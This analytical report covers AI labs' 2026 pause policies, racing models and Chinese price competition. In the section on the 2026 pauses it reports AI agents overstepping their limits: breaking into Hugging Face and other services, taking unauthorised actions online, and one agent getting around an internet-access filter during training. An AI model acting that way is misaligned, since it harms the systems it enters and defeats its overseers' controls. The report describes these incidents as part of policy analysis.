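| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
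| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No delay |

The last row covers the case the appendix leaves out, which is the one the futility argument is about. Anthropic still promises to wait when it has a lead or when its competitors are already careful. Version 3.4 of the policy, dated 8 July, still included the appendix.

### Other reasons for dropping it

Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) also wrote that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models arrive before such trials finish.

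The old promise also gave the company a reason not to find out that its model was dangerous, since it would then have to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said the promise put pressure on staff to understate what a model could do, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

Anthropic counts parts of the original policy as successes. It put its stronger safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks by early 2026. Competitors therefore responded to a unilateral step, which is some evidence against premise 1. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on a model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its commitments would lead to legislation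 or a treaty, but that neither had happened.

In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim accepts Anthropic's logic on its own terms but objects to the word "cannot" in the policy. He argues that "will not" would be more accurate because Anthropic could pause alone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* criticizes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for lacking robust commitments against releasing models they consider highly dangerous. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has abandoned its experiment in restricting itself.

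Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to accept it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break under pressure. They still see a loss, because a pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic considered the danger serious and might have pushed governments to act. They don't think it would have the same effect if Anthropic published a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying the release. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

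Anthropic's argument assumes not only that competitors would continue, but also that Anthropic is more careful than the labs that would overtake it, which any lab can say about itself, and that it needs to be at the frontier to do useful safety research. Kaplan adds that a company that stopped training frontier models while others continued would lose its credibility on risk. These are better arguments against leaving the race than against pausing for a few months, because a lab that pauses can keep studying the models it has already built.

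### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused first, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July. The company writes that it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

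Part of this was a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products had continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI says the halt carried out its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it finds it cannot safeguard. OpenAI decides when that commitment applies, much as Anthropic did under its old promise.

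On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would delay GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the July attack, because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing a model of its own for this reason. The news agency AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the delay.

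Anthropic's pauses followed incidents involving its own models. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

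Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Stopping tests does not by itself slow development, but Anthropic also suspended, for several weeks, the riskier environments in which its unreleased models learn by trial and error. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. By then Anthropic was also allowing outside tests again, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

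OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

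News broke on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This delayed the release of a finished model, whereas the pause three days earlier had stopped development work.

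All of these pauses followed a security failure or a worrying test result. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was the exception.

### What competitors and customers did meanwhile

Competitors kept releasing models. Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest training run was on hold. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, but restricted access at first. The labs that had paused also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it described its pauses, and OpenAI released Astra two days later.

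These releases are weak evidence of how competitors respond to a pause. A model released in August was in development well before July, so its maker would probably have released it then anyway. Outsiders cannot tell whether a competitor took advantage of a pause, because they cannot see whether it moved staff or chips into research during those weeks.

The pauses have done no obvious damage to revenue. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, and by 29 September Axios put it near $70 billion. If both figures are right, revenue grew by up to 75% in about seven weeks, during which OpenAI's largest run was on hold for a time and its second pause began. But the later figure comes from unnamed sources, and OpenAI launched its best model in between. Reuters' figure for Anthropic, more than $65 billion at the end of July, comes from a single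 unnamed source. It also dates from the start of the pauses, so it cannot show their effect.

A training pause should not hurt revenue immediately. Customers pay for models that are already on sale, and chips freed from training can serve more of them. The loss comes later, if the next model is late and a competitor's is better. A slowdown that also took chips away from customers would cost the company more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that spends all its compute on safety research for 7.5 months before developing at its usual pace. Customers would get no service during those months and would lose about 4% of the service's value over five years.

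Some competitors also slowed down, which seems to contradict the prediction that none would. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped, and Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

The overlap probably had a common cause, though. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just discovered that their agents were attacking real computers, and both had reason to fix their training environments whatever the other did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' open letter on pacing instead. Neither explanation shows that one company's pause led another to pause. The overlap also makes it harder to tell how far a lab would fall behind if it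 paused alone, because two labs that stop for similar lengths of time lose little ground to each other.

Nolan describes two companies each trying to appear more attentive to safety than the other without slowing so much that customers leave. Both were reportedly preparing to go public, so they had reason to reassure investors about safety as well as growth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies had not yet made full use of the time, because serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

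### One lab wins the prize, but all share the danger

A lab whose agents break into another company has to deal with the police, regulators and angry customers itself, so pausing to fix the problem can be in its own interest. But if a catastrophe would destroy every lab, each lab would count only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* builds a model of competing companies around this difference.

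Three labs each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win it. The gain to a lab from finishing a month earlier, as a share of its expected payoff, is

r + κ × π × (N − 1) / N,

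where r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how strongly the prize depends on finishing early, π is the prize's share of the industry's value and N is the number of labs. In Gan's main example, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075, π is 0.5 and N is 3. The gain is then 0.25% + 2.5%, or 2.75%.

A lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if its own delay raises the industry's chance of survival by at least 2.75%. Since each lab contributes a third of the danger, a month's delay at all three would have to raise that chance by about 8.3%. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, none would fall behind in the contest for the prize, and the labs would accept a month's delay for an improvement of only 0.25%.

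Racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research and get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs themselves, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%.

Gan assumed that labs spend half of their compute on research and chose κ to produce that result, rather than measuring how strongly labs compete. The model therefore cannot show that competition makes real labs go so fast. The 75% risk at full speed is the same illustrative figure from AI Futures Project that he uses in his two-country model. If that risk is 25% instead, the best common rule lowers it to about 4%, and competition explains less of the gap.

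The table shows Gan's risk figures for when one lab slows down alone. It also shows that lab's delay and its chance of winning the prize, which follow from his formulas.

| Share of compute the restrained lab spends on research | Months it finishes behind its competitors | Its chance of the prize | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three do the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 0 | 33% | 75% | 75% |
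| 10% | 10 | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 14 | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 49 | 1% | 57% | 6% |

In this model, a lab that unilaterally cuts its research to a fifth of the usual amount gives up more than 40% of its chance of winning, but lowers the risk to everyone by seven percentage points. If it almost stops, it achieves 27% of the risk reduction that all three labs would achieve by doing the same.

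Its competitors do slow down in that last case, from 50% to 35% of their compute, but most of the benefit does not depend on their response. If they carried on at 50%, Gan's formulas would still give a risk of about 61%, because one of the three sources of danger would have become much safer. Anthropic, in arguing for dropping its promise, assumed that the remaining labs become more dangerous when a careful one falls behind. Gan's model leaves out that possibility and anything the slower lab might have taught the others about safety.

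The model also suggests why the pauses of 2026 are a weak test. With the same value of κ, finishing two weeks late lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 32.6%, and finishing six weeks late lowers it to about 31%. Even if the model were exactly right, nobody could detect effects that small in a few months of revenue figures.

### Pledges that leave speed free

If all three labs merely promised to keep to the slow pace, each could gain by breaking its promise. At that pace, a month of extra speed would add little danger but would improve the lab's odds of winning the prize as much as ever. Gan therefore expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail even if every lab makes it.

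He applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but it sets no speed limit and no penalties. Audits might still reduce risk by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs in the model would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, putting all their remaining compute into capability research. The risk would still fall from 75% to 54%, but adding a common speed limit would lower it to 4%.

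More competitors make the problem worse. In the main version of Gan's model, labs would use 11% of their compute for capability research if there were two of them, 50% if there were three, and as much as they could if there were four or five. This is awkward for a government that wants both a slowdown and enough competition to keep prices down.

A stranger remedy in the paper is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so racing would no longer improve a lab's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so the lab would have to take into account all the danger its research added. In the model, this slows the labs to the same pace as the common rule. In practice, labs would keep some findings private or publish them late, and Chinese labs could read whatever was published. The idea also conflicts with Amodei's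 plan to stop Chinese developers from learning from American models.

### Progress that competitors cannot see

Fear of a catastrophe can sometimes hold companies back without a common rule. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change their speed at any moment and immediately see what the other is doing. Safety research advances steadily in the background, more slowly than the companies can develop AI. There is no danger unless the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, in which case a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits.

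Suppose that both companies' profits grow by 20% a year if both race, but by only 10% if both slow down to match the pace of safety research, which advances at half their top speed. Both then do better by slowing down together if racing brings a risk of disaster of more than about 10% a year. This comparison counts only the companies' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to slow down.

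Whether the two companies actually slow down depends on how high the risk is. At low risk, both race. At high risk, racing is no longer stable, but pacing, as Fudenberg and Koh call it, is stable. In between, either can happen, so each company's behaviour depends on what it expects the other to do.

Under the pacing arrangement, a company that is ahead may stop while its competitor continues at full speed. The leader moves a certain distance beyond safety research, then waits until either safety research or the competitor catches up. It can let the competitor come closer because the follower adds no danger until it passes the leader. The leader chooses to wait because waiting is profitable, even though it knows the competitor is still racing.

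This works less well if companies can hide what they have built. In another version of the model, companies can see each other's progress only when AI systems are deployed, after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a company that secretly speeds up build a larger lead before the other can respond. If both have agreed to move at half speed and one secretly goes at full speed, it will be one month of full-speed work ahead after two months, and three months ahead after six.

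Release delays can therefore make it harder for companies to coordinate the pace of development. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its competitors could not tell from the missing release whether it had also stopped improving the model. Anthropic's hold on general releases creates the same uncertainty, unless embedded evaluators can see its unreleased models.

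## Cheap Chinese models and the customers of American labs

American labs that slowed down could lose customers as well as part of their lead, because cheaper models would have time to improve. The labs first had to take that threat seriously in January 2025.

### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3, a model about as capable as GPT-4, for $5.6 million. The next month it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and charged very little for it. As RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes, technology stocks plunged because investors had assumed that frontier AI needed far more money and hardware. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%.

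Altman called R1 impressive for its price and wrote on X on 27 January that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The remark suggests that a cheap rival made an American lab hurry, but it is weak evidence that R1 sped up American research, because a company can release a finished model sooner without developing the next one any faster. OpenAI released o3-mini four days after the post, but it had announced that timing in December, before R1 appeared.

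DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered a single training run. Bank of America called it "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which would have cost about $1 billion.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted the $5.6 million figure but argued that it fit the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. The American models that people compared with V3 were up to a year older, so matching them should have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat worse, which he counted as another factor of two, so a training cost one eighth that of the American models would have been normal.

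Amodei said that Anthropic's comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. An on-trend model would have cost an eighth as much, so DeepSeek's $5.6 million beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million. But the fourfold rate behind that trend was Amodei's guess. In 2020 his team had estimated a rate of 1.68 a year from better algorithms alone, leaving out cheaper hardware. At that rate, an on-trend model would have cost about 30% as much as Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, that would be about $9 million, clearly more than DeepSeek's $5.6 million.

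His prediction about what would happen next was better supported. He argued that labs spend the savings from cheaper training on training smarter models, because those models are worth so much. By November 2026 Anthropic alone had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 had expected cheaper training to reduce demand for chips.

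### Prices and scores in late 2026

DeepSeek's next big release, V4, came out in April 2026 and caused no comparable panic. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest moves were in the shares of other Chinese companies. Two domestic competitors, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, fell more than 9%.

These are list prices for output tokens, which cost more than input tokens:

| Model | Maker | Price per million output tokens |
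|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $20 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | $3.96 at peak hours, $1.98 otherwise |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | $1.32 at peak hours, $0.66 otherwise |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $1.20 |

The prices come from Minfin's *ШІ-моделі різко дешевшають* (2026), Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* and Samaa TV's *DeepSeek announces major API price hike amid booming demand for AI models*. They show that American and Chinese models overlap in price. Kimi K3 costs three quarters as much per token as Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's small model costs less than DeepSeek's during Chinese office hours. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at about half the promotional prices of the GPT-5.6 models.

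The best models are still American. Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index in September. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reported that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, GLM-5.3 45 and Kimi K3 44 in a comparison from the same month. By late November the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one had grown from about 12 points to 18.

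The price gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over the summer. In early July, Luna cost $6 per million output tokens, about 21 times as much as V4 Flash at $0.28. OpenAI then cut the price of Luna by 80% and of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20%, while Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5 (Liu, 2026, *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*). American prices overall fell by almost a quarter from mid-July, according to an index cited in Finance.ua's *OpenAI та Anthropic знижують ціни на ШІ-моделі*.

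Chinese competition and competition among the American labs both contributed to these cuts. OpenAI had secured a lot of computing power at prices well below today's and believed this would help it in a price war with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*. By October the two were openly competing on price and OpenAI was gaining ground, according to the headline of Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026).

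### A low price and too few chips

DeepSeek launched V4 Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens and soon offered a 75% discount. In May it made the discounted price of $0.87 permanent, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*. Three months later it raised the price again, to more than the original $3.48 at peak hours. The price of cached input rose twelvefold, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版上线 调用价格大幅上涨* (2026).

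A shortage of chips is the most likely reason. When V4 came out, DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the hardware to serve the Pro version to most customers. Chris McGuire noted this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* and added that a price is irrelevant if the company cannot supply the product. DeepSeek said the new peak rates would help it "allocate resources more reasonably". An analyst quoted in Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization* also saw them as a way to shift work that can wait to quieter hours.

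Peak hours are 9 am to noon and 2 pm to 6 pm in Beijing, when it is evening or night in the United States. An American company that uses V4 Pro during its own office hours therefore pays $1.98, half the peak price but still more than twice what it paid in July. This off-peak demand from abroad helps DeepSeek because it uses chips that would otherwise be idle.

McGuire thinks government subsidies probably helped keep the earlier prices low, along with the research costs that DeepSeek saved through distillation. He gives no figure for the subsidies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company sets prices to recover its costs, which would leave thin margins but no deliberate loss. Efficiency also explains some of the low price. V4 uses a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only a small part of the model for each request, and it needs much less computing than V3 to handle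 long texts.

The reason for DeepSeek's low prices matters if American labs slow down. If DeepSeek is cheap because it is efficient, it can stay cheap with many more customers. If it relies on subsidies, each new customer costs the Chinese state money, and if it lacks chips, it cannot serve them at any price. Customers leaving slower American labs would then push Chinese prices up, as they seem to have done in August.

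Serving customers also uses chips that Chinese labs need for research. An American lab that gains customers can spend the revenue on more chips, but export controls limit what a Chinese lab can buy with extra revenue. DeepSeek is trying to get around this limit by securing a gigawatt of computing capacity, including a huge data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Investor.bg's *DeepSeek планира значително увеличение на цените за AI моделите си*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity with the most advanced chips costs about $50 billion, though building in China is usually cheaper.

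McGuire's point about supply has a limit, because a shortage of chips in China restricts only what DeepSeek itself can sell. V4 is an open-weight model, so American and European companies can run it on their own chips and sell access to it. Ollama, a platform for running open models, has been adding capacity in the United States and Europe to meet demand for V4 Flash.

### Four ways low prices could undercut a slowdown

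Low Chinese prices could turn an American slowdown into a loss in four ways:

1. American labs lose revenue and can no longer pay for as much compute.
2. Customers move to models with weaker safeguards.
3. Customers get used to Chinese models and stay with them after American labs speed up again.
4. American labs cut safety testing to hold their market share.

Many customers have already moved some of their work. Dan Robinson's start-up Detail, which finds software bugs, shifted 90% of its workload from Claude and Google's Gemini to custom models and the Chinese GLM family. DoorDash and Airbnb have said they use Chinese models to save money. New tools send routine work to a cheap model and only the difficult parts to Claude or ChatGPT. Executives who use these tools say they can cut the cost of some tasks by up to 95%. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses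 switching "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to different models, open models processed 13% of the text in April and more than half in August. Yet TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic still received almost two thirds of the money spent there. Since Anthropic handled less than half of the text, it must have earned at least nearly twice as much per token as the other providers did on average. Customers gave the cheap models most of the work and kept paying Anthropic for the part they cared about most. Vercel's users are developers who can easily switch, so its figures probably overstate how far other businesses have moved.

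### The revenue test

Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI has grown quickly, which suggests that cheap models are not depriving American labs of money. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $65 billion at the end of July 2026 and about $81 billion at the end of October. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's in 2025, or a little under $14 billion, and that its run rate is now near $50 billion.

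The $70 billion in annualized revenue that Axios reported for OpenAI in September was wrong. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected it on 8 October. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, investors had heard that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 70% and applied this to their own estimate of $40 billion. The correction removes the apparent 75% jump during OpenAI's pauses. Growth over the year is still strong, but the two companies calculate their run rates differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

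All this growth happened while cheap alternatives were available and prices were falling fast. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. Usage grew faster than prices fell. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan expects that even another 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its present pace.

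So cheap rivals do not stop American labs from earning more as long as those labs keep improving their models. The test cannot show what would happen if the improvements stopped. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old. Many customers would keep using the older models during a six-month halt, so the halt would not necessarily cost Anthropic 80% of its revenue. But customers would have less reason to pay extra for those models once a cheap one became as good.

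Morningstar's figures give a rough idea of how fast this could happen. A fall from $17 to 50 cents in about 22 months means that the price of a given level of performance halves every 4.3 months. Suppose that a lab keeps selling the same model and has to match the market:

| Time without a better model | Fall in the market price of its performance | Growth in usage needed to keep revenue level |
|---|---|---|
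| 6 weeks | 20% | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 62% | 2.6 times |
| 12 months | 85% | 6.9 times |

The table applies to a single lab that slows down while everybody else carries on. It is too pessimistic for a whole country slowing down, because American labs cause much of the fall in prices and would cause less of it if they all slowed down. Locked-in customers would also pay more than the market price for a while.

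Anthropic went through a mild version of this in the third quarter of 2026, when its quarterly growth dropped from 145% to 45%. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though he mentions that demand may also be weaker in summer. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and its revenue run rate jumped within a month (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Investors had just cut their year-end forecast to about $74 billion, which the company passed two months early.

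This episode suggests that revenue depends on staying close to the best model. But Anthropic's growth only slowed, and the competitor that made its models look weak was American.

### From lost revenue to less compute

A lab that loses revenue does not have to give up compute immediately. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion. In the third quarter it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute, which implies compute spending of about $10 billion. Its cash alone would cover spending at that rate for more than three years.

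Future bills are much larger. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year. If its revenue stopped growing at $81 billion, it would be short by roughly $52 billion a year, and its cash would last two and a half years. This assumes that its costs other than compute stayed at about 30% of that $81 billion, the share implied by its third-quarter profit margin. If revenue fell by half, the cash would last about 17 months. Both estimates leave out the proceeds of its share offering and any income from renting unused capacity to others.

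Lost revenue would barely reduce Anthropic's compute during a slowdown of six or 12 months. The company has to pay for most of its cloud contracts whether it uses them or not, so it would still have the chips. The same contracts would make a longer slowdown dangerous, because Anthropic could not cut its largest cost to match its income.

Investors could react before a lab runs out of cash. When Anthropic's growth slowed, the valuation under discussion fell from $2 trillion to around $1.5 trillion. A company that relies on selling shares to pay for its data centres cannot ignore such a fall. OpenAI's finances may be weaker than Anthropic's, and lost revenue would hurt a lab with less cash sooner.

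A lab that has chosen to slow down partly intends to use less compute for capability research. The loss does harm if it takes money from safety research or leaves the lab unable to speed up again when a rival gets close.

### Where the lost revenue goes

Revenue that American labs lose to Chinese models does not necessarily go to Chinese labs. If an American business switches from Claude to DeepSeek's V4 Flash on an American cloud service, it pays the cloud company instead of Anthropic. DeepSeek may get nothing, because the model's permissive licence lets others charge for access. The money then pays for chips in the United States. Businesses that run the model on their own hardware pay no AI lab.

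Some customers choose cheap American models instead. Microsoft has introduced a set of small models. Nvidia offers a family called Nemotron and has backed Reflection, a start-up that builds open models. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell cheaper models, so they keep some of the business their flagship models lose.

This weakens the link between prices and the balance of power. The futility argument holds only if the rival gains ground, and a Chinese lab gains little compute when someone in the United States hosts its model. It does gain reputation and free improvements to its software from outside developers. DeepSeek also earns money from customers who pay it directly, and popularity abroad should help it as it raises capital and prepares to sell shares. But American labs lose more than Chinese labs gain, because the models can be copied for free and because the same work costs much less on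 the cheaper model.

### Weaker safeguards

Some evidence supports the fear that customers would move to less safe models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts Chinese access to chips, and newer Chinese models may do better. But anyone with the skill to retrain an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

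How much harm this does depends on who switches. A start-up that uses GLM to look for bugs is no more likely to build a weapon than when it used Claude. Criminals can download an open-weight model today, whether or not American labs slow down. What they can do with it depends much more on how capable the best open models are than on market share. If Chinese labs learn from American ones, slower progress at American labs would also slow the improvement of open models.

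Accidents, however, become a bigger problem as more businesses use an agent that strangers can easily trick into leaking data or deleting files, even if all those businesses mean well. Using American models doesn't guarantee safety from such accidents, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents showed.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt ...". *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes a related warning that strict Western rules could let companies in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither warning is a forecast.

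### Do customers get locked in?

Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the most important contest is over adoption. He argues that a country gains power from AI by using it widely, and that a cheap, open model that is good enough may spread faster than the best one. He expects this most in poorer countries, where people choose among the tools they can afford. People already download Chinese models from Hugging Face more often than American ones.

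Research on lock-in among businesses has found that it helps an American company. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has 54% of the market for AI coding tools in large companies. Anthropic's customers have built Claude Code into the automated systems that test and release their software, and into their regulatory compliance procedures. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but the difficulty of switching does not fade in this way.

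Other customers switch easily. DeepSeek's share of usage on Vercel rose from 1% in April to 17% in May. These new customers can leave just as quickly, and tools that choose a model for each request make switching even easier.

This makes it hard to argue both that customers will abandon American labs during a slowdown and that they will never return. If switching is easy, a lab can win its customers back with a better model, as Anthropic may have done in October. If switching is hard, most customers will not leave during a slowdown of a few months. In a long slowdown, though, American labs could permanently lose many potential customers who have not yet chosen a provider, such as ministries in countries that are only starting to use AI.

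### Cutting tests to keep customers

Price pressure gives labs a reason to test less. At the rate in Morningstar's figures, the market price of a given level of performance falls by about 15% a month, and a lab that tests a new model for another month has to keep selling its old one while that price falls. Profit margins leave little room for price cuts. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, so an extra price cut of 11% would have eliminated that profit if usage and costs had stayed the same.

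Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But that warning concerns AI that builds its own successors, not prices. Altman's 2025 promise to bring releases forward comes closer to a reaction to a cheap rival, but he did not say OpenAI would skip any tests.

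The labs' conduct in late 2026 points the other way. OpenAI cut its prices on 22 September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds within a week, during the price war. In October, Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would not pace development on its own. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay. Both companies responded to cheap competitors by lowering prices and releasing more economical models. Outsiders can see those responses, but shorter or less thorough testing is much harder to detect, so the labs' public decisions do not rule out cuts to testing.

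## Token efficiency when the most capable model is held back

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions, and released a cheaper model called GPT-6.1 Sol. Its best public model, GPT-6 Astra, had been on sale for less than a month. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the new model as nearly as intelligent as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the token price. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

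OpenAI's customers therefore went without a more capable model, but most of what the existing one could do became far cheaper. A slowdown that caps only the best model's capability could have the same result. Efficiency gains would keep changing how much work AI does, who can afford it and how many chips a lab has left for research.

OpenAI's own tests, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* and Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* report them, give costs per task. Dividing each cost ratio by the price ratio of one fifth gives a rough idea of how many tokens Sol used:

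| Test | Score | Sol's cost compared with Astra's | Sol's tokens compared with Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | Equal | About a fifth | About the same |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | Sol 2.1 points lower | About a seventh | About 30% fewer |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research) | Astra highest, at 68.1% | $5.47 against $23.80 | About 15% more |

Sol is cheap mainly because its price per token is low. The last column may make Sol look better than it is, because its cached input costs only a tenth as much as Astra's. A low token price can mean that the model needs less computing per token or that OpenAI accepts a smaller profit. Only a reduction in computing frees any chips.

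A limit on capability keeps the hardest tasks out of reach, however cheap tokens become. But it does not restrict how much work models can do just below that level. Someone who could afford a swarm of Astra agents can run about five times as many agents on Sol for the same money.

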